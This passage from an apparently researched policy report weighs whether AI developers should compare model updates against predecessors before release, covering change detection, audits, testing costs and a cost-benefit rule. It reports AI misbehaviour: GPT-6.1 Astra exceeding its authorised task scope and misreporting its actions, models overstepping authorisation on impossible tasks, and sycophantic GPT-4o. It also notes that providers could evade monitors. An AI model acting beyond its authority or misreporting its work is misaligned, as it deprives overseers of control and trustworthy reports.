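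Every model favoured elite founders on the original pitch. When Facchini tested six models on six pitches in October 2026, the advantage appeared in 35 of the 36 combinations. The old audit was therefore still a good guide to which bias to look for, but its estimate of the bias's size was no longer accurate. The study covers one task, and Facchini developed its main hypotheses after seeing the first two rounds of data.

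These changes matter because New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and none of the companies Facchini examined promises that much notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral state a standard notice period of six months, but they gave about three months for GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large 2411.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders can cheaply monitor a model for changes without knowing what the developer has changed. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour, recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply, and compared the averages over time. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

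Researchers monitored 189 API services (each a model offered by a particular provider) for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might have expected to be stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details.

None of the suspected changes was in the 19 OpenAI services monitored. This doesn't contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because most of the year Facchini studied came after the monitoring, and the alarm was designed to ignore small shifts.

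Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output text. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied in probability, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model starts giving the same word every time.

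The method uses five such prompts and sends each one three times. If a model is unchanged and its two words are equally likely, one prompt will return the same word all three times with a probability of about 25%, and all five will do so with a probability of only about 0.1%. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, the researchers found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven might be real updates, but they have not been directly confirmed.

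A related problem is a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. To detect this, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about obscure facts that a model answers the same way each time, including some it consistently gets wrong, and compare the reseller's answers with those from a reference copy. Seven of the 28 services they checked were inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. In simulations, the method had a 95% chance of detecting a substitution that affected only 15% of requests.

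All these methods detect that something has changed, but not whether it matters. They can flag a harmless server upgrade and might miss a small change to one safety filter. They also detect changes only after the update, when the predecessor may already be gone, so a customer who wants to find out what got worse needs to have saved the old version's answers to a useful set of prompts.

Providers can make monitoring harder, intentionally or not. They could recognise the test prompts and keep those answers consistent while changing how the model answers other prompts. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which prevented one-token requests there, though OpenAI's own API still allowed them.

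Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies' terms restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's prohibit it explicitly, while the other five, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, restrict using the service for competing products. A company could try to apply that restriction to a benchmark. A university researcher who isn't building a rival model might well be safe, but would be taking a risk. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

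### Outside auditors or internal review

An outside auditor could help most with decisions like the one OpenAI faced over the self-harm regression in GPT-5.6, when it had conflicting evidence and a commercial reason to launch. An auditor could have checked how many relevant conversations the online experiment included and asked for more if there were too few. Before release, an auditor can also compare both versions and record exactly which weights, prompts and filters the company tested.

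At least one commentator also doubts that internal review will keep working as models improve. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, published in February 2026, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process was "breaking down" and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5. Anthropic had itself called its assessments more subjective than it would like.

The main argument for internal review is that a company's staff know what they meant to change and can act quickly. OpenAI began repairing GPT-4o late on a Sunday night, when waiting for an auditor's approval would have made little sense. Holding back a good update also keeps its improvements from users. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts. Giving auditors access to weights and user conversations creates security and privacy risks,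 and auditors who depend on the company for fees or future access may hesitate to criticise it.

Publishing the results after release lets outsiders judge the decision, as they can with GPT-5.6. But by then users have already been exposed to any harm, and the company usually chooses what to publish. Anthropic compared Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 even though its policy didn't require it, while OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

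OpenAI worked with more than 170 outside mental health experts on its October 2025 update, which by its own measurements reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. This suggests that outsiders can help improve an update, but it doesn't show that they found a regression the company had missed, which would be the best evidence for involving them in release decisions.

A reasonable compromise would be to leave most updates to internal review and require an outside opinion before release when the company's own tests show a significant regression on a serious harm. Urgent fixes could be released before the outside review. Auditors could also examine a random sample of the other updates after release, which would show how often internal reviewers approve an update that an outsider would have stopped. They would use preserved copies of both versions. This should be feasible at Anthropic, which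 has promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists.

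## What comparison costs in money and delay

A release gate costs money and delays the new version. AI companies publish little about the money. More is known about the delay, which is probably the larger burden for a popular product.

### Automated tests and human studies

Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat for almost every update. Suppose a tester runs 2,000 prompts three times each on both versions, and each answer is about 1,000 tokens long. The resulting 12 million tokens would cost $300 at an assumed price of $25 per million. Using another model to grade the answers might double or triple the bill. The tests can run on many machines at once, so the comparison could finish within hours.

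People grade much more slowly. If a specialist who charges $100 an hour takes five minutes per answer, grading one answer to each prompt from each version takes about 333 hours and costs about $33,000. Methods that need fewer labels are therefore valuable. At the same pace, DISCERN's typical reduction in labels would cut grading time from about 242 hours to 27.

The cost of audits by AI agents falls somewhere in between. The roughly 4,100 investigations that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1 would cost about $20,000 if each used 200,000 tokens. All these prices are assumptions, and a developer pays less for its own computing than its customers do. But human grading would be cheaper than automated grading only if the assumptions were badly wrong.

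A large release involves both automated tests and slower work by people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers fixed sets of jailbreak prompts and conversations with simulated users, which a computer can rerun for any later update. It also includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Outside teams need access to the model and time to interpret what they find, so a developer can't easily ask them to repeat the work after every small change. Uplift trials are slower still, because researchers must recruit volunteers and wait for them to attempt the tasks.

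### Testing time and the pace of releases

In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month testing deadline. In its review that October, it said the extra days had improved the results because its teams had more time to refine their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Some tests had still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

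Three days hardly matter, but the admission suggests that a tight deadline can make tests worse. Anthropic spent the extra time on testing, so the admission is not evidence for testing less.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers days where it had once allowed months, according to *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that an unnamed current tester called this "reckless". Both articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Better automation could explain part of the reduction, but not another complaint in the report, that OpenAI had stopped testing rigorously for risks such as biological weapons.

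Less than two weeks after that report, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's account of the failure suggests that a test was missing, so more days of the same tests would probably not have helped.

How much a delay matters depends on how often a company releases updates. DeepSeek's ten releases under the alias `deepseek-chat` came 63 days apart on average. The 143 changelogs that The Future Society analysed came from five developers over 16 months, an average of one every 17 days for each developer. The EU Code describes a minimum of about four weeks as appropriate for most evaluations, which is nearly half of DeepSeek's average interval and longer than the average gap between changelogs.

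A company that fully assessed every update at that pace would need to run several assessments at once. It might prefer to combine many changes into one release, which would require fewer tests but make a regression harder to trace, as in April 2026, when Anthropic shortened Claude Code's replies on the same day it launched Opus 4.7.

### Releases held back in 2026

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a comparison with a predecessor stopping a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within a task's authorised scope and reporting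 what it had done.

The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want. OpenAI had to weigh this against the unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont describes a delay and Gangwar a cancellation, but OpenAI later released a different version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

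Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so customers lost out by waiting. The failed comparison may not have been the only cause of the delay, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week before it announced the decision.

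Anthropic has also accepted long delays, though for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). On 30 November he announced that the next model would be delayed by six weeks, or longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safeguards by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

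News reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed. Johnson writes that the company delayed the model's public release and limited employees' use of it, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) says that the company delayed training. According to Johnson, Anthropic needed the time to develop protections against misuse and unauthorised actions, not to compare two versions.

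Estimates of the expense and delay a gate adds should separate testing from repair. A comparison may take five days and then reveal a fault that takes six weeks to repair. If the model needed the repair, only the five days should be attributed to testing.

### The industry's case against fixed reviews

The most detailed objection to regular reviews comes from Microsoft. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission on a draft of the EU Code of Practice, Microsoft argued that reporting on adherence and adequacy assessments every six months was "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing "redundant documentation". It wanted companies to update their reports only after a major shift in a model's risk profile. Germany's parliamentary lobby register lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the company behind the submission,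 which was sent to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025 (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025).

Microsoft also opposed a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, because this could lock in current methods when companies should be developing better automation. In April it added, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, that few outside experts could assess these risks and that compulsory outside assessment would use up limited resources. Microsoft would encourage outside assessment only if a model posed additional risks compared with existing models, its developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and the developer could find a qualified assessor. Twelve European digital associations also found the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to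 Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its argument about staff is good. An engineer who spends a week documenting that one model hasn't changed can't spend that week looking for faults in a model that has. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month interval, a deadline it set for itself, also supports this argument.

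Competition makes each day of delay more expensive. If a careful company loses customers to a less careful one, its caution may not make those customers any safer. City AM describes OpenAI's shorter tests as part of a race with Google, Meta and xAI. Johnson reports that Amodei, even while announcing a delay, suggested Anthropic would not simply let competitors overtake it. This pressure is an argument against one company acting alone and for rules that apply to all of them.

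Delay can also keep a safer model from users. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they are authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Every day spent on further tests of Astra left customers with Sol, which did far worse on this test. Sol's rate in ordinary use was presumably much lower, since most tasks are easier and the safeguards are on, but strict release requirements would still have prolonged the problem.

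The main reply, as in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, is that a small update doesn't need a large review. An automated rerun that costs a few hundred dollars need not take safety staff away from other work for long. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also judged the draft's most intensive requirements "(mostly) feasible for big companies", though he had other concerns about the draft.

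Microsoft got part of what it wanted in the final Code, which lets companies skip the six-monthly report in some cases, and Microsoft signed it. Under Microsoft's own proposal, companies would report only after a major shift in risk, but they would still need a way to detect the shift. A cheap automated comparison of every update would detect it reasonably well for the risks the comparison covers, so the two sides' positions are closer than they appear in the argument over paperwork.

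### A rule for deciding when to compare

A company could decide whether to compare two versions before release by weighing the expected benefit against the cost. It should compare first if:

p × q × H > C + D × v

- p is the chance that the update contains a serious regression.
- q is the chance that the comparison catches it.
- H is the harm avoided by catching it before release.
- C is the cost of the tests.
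- D is the number of days the release has to wait.
- v is the value lost on each of those days.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a full comparison catches 50% of serious regressions, each of which would do $200 million of harm. The tests cost $0.3 million and delay the release by five days, and each day of delay costs $0.2 million, so the total cost is $0.3 million + 5 × $0.2 million = $1.3 million. A quick automated screen catches only 30% of serious regressions, but its tests cost $0.02 million and delay the release by a tenth of a day, for a total of $0.04 million.

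| Update and test | p | q | Expected benefit | Cost | Compare first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large update, full comparison | 2% | 0.5 | $2 million | $1.3 million | Yes |
| Small update, full comparison | 0.1% | 0.5 | $0.1 million | $1.3 million | No |
| Small update, automated screen | 0.1% | 0.3 | $0.06 million | $0.04 million | Yes |

The full comparison is worthwhile if the chance of a serious regression is above 1.3%. Delay accounts for $1 million of its cost, so halving the delay would save more than making the tests free.

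The hardest number to estimate is p. The closest thing to a real failure rate is one bad version of GPT-4o among five, which is compatible with a p from about 0.5% to 72%. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected benefit would range from $0.5 million to $72 million, so this evidence isn't enough to decide whether to compare. A company that kept records of its own updates could estimate p better. The records would also help it estimate q, which is close to zero if nobody has written a test for the fault.

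Most importantly, the rule ignores who bears the harm. Suppose the company pays the whole $1.3 million but would suffer only 10% of the harm, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. For the large update, the comparison's expected benefit to the company is $0.2 million, so the company would skip it. For society as a whole, the comparison would be worth $0.7 million more than it costs. This is the main reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer. Regulators could require the comparison, or courts could make the company pay for more of the damage. The problem is worse if the victims are not customers, as in a cyber attack, because they bear some of the risk and may get none of the benefit of a faster release.

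The rule also leaves out false alarms. If a comparison has a 10% chance of delaying a harmless update by another 20 days, its average cost rises by $0.4 million, and the break-even chance of a serious regression rises from 1.3% to about 1.7%.

For a catastrophe, the calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm. Both numbers are guesses, and a company could justify almost any decision by adjusting them slightly. A fixed limit on acceptable risk is probably better for catastrophes, though somebody still has to choose the limit.

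### Ways to shorten the delay

Sorting updates into tiers saves the most. In the earlier example of a company that makes 200 updates a year, a quick test sends 27 of them to full assessment. At the invented prices above, the quick tests and full assessments would together cost about $43 million, compared with $260 million for fully assessing every update. Sorting fails whenever the quick test cannot detect what has changed.

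Reusing earlier results helps most with slow human studies. If a new version is no more capable than its predecessor at biology, the developer can reasonably rely on last year's uplift trial. Reuse fails when something besides the model has changed, such as the test software. In virology, a change in test software reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It therefore makes sense to rerun the predecessor on the cheap automated tests and reuse only results that are expensive to repeat.

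Outside evaluators can work faster if they don't have to start from nothing each time. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models. With this access, they could begin testing before the release is ready. But the last round of training may change the model after they test it, and evaluators who work inside a company for months may become less willing to criticise the company.

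A limited rollout gives some users the update while testing continues. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. If a company with 500 million users gives an update to 1% of them first, a fault reaches 5 million people instead of 500 million. The Future Society's article mentions the faulty CrowdStrike update, which crashed 8.5 million computers. A gradual release could have let engineers halt the update after the first crashes.

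A crash is easy to notice, but harm from a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions may take weeks to appear, and that person may give its answers a thumbs-up in the meantime. The first users may also be unrepresentative. If they are large organisations, for example, their use will show little about how the model treats a lonely person late at night. If a fault seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 5 million people will produce about five cases, and the company might not connect them with the update. The people harmed will have been test subjects, perhaps without knowing it.

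**Fast rollback** limits the damage from faults that get through, so it reduces H in the rule and weakens the case for waiting. It works only if someone finds the fault quickly. OpenAI took four days to start rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o, so halving the 24-hour rollback would have saved only half a day. A company also can't recall weapon instructions that a model has already given out, or undo every action that an agent has taken on someone's behalf. And if the update was meant to fix a dangerous flaw in the predecessor, rolling back restores that flaw.

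Safety patches need an emergency route, with a full review after release. If a newly discovered jailbreak did $1 million of harm a day, waiting five days for the full comparison would cost $5.3 million. That exceeds the comparison's $2 million benefit, even if the patch had a 2% chance of causing a serious regression. In that case, the developer should release the patch after a few hours of automated tests. In October 2024, Anthropic described a similar plan to rapidly retrain its filters and test them against the new jailbreak. If it couldn't patch the problem at once, it would adjust the model's prompt to reinforce the safety constraints. OpenAI similarly reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing its prompt before the rollback.

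This route is easy to abuse because a company in a hurry can describe many updates as safety fixes. A hurried patch can also cause new problems, such as blocking harmless requests. The later review may change little, since withdrawing a bad patch could bring back the problem it fixed.

A company could reduce these problems by setting a deadline for the review and limiting the emergency route to changes that only restrict the model, such as a tighter filter or a stricter prompt. Retraining the main model should qualify only if nothing else will stop the harm, because even narrow training can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. The company could also publish how often it uses the route, which would give a regulator reason to ask questions if, for example, a third of its updates were emergencies.
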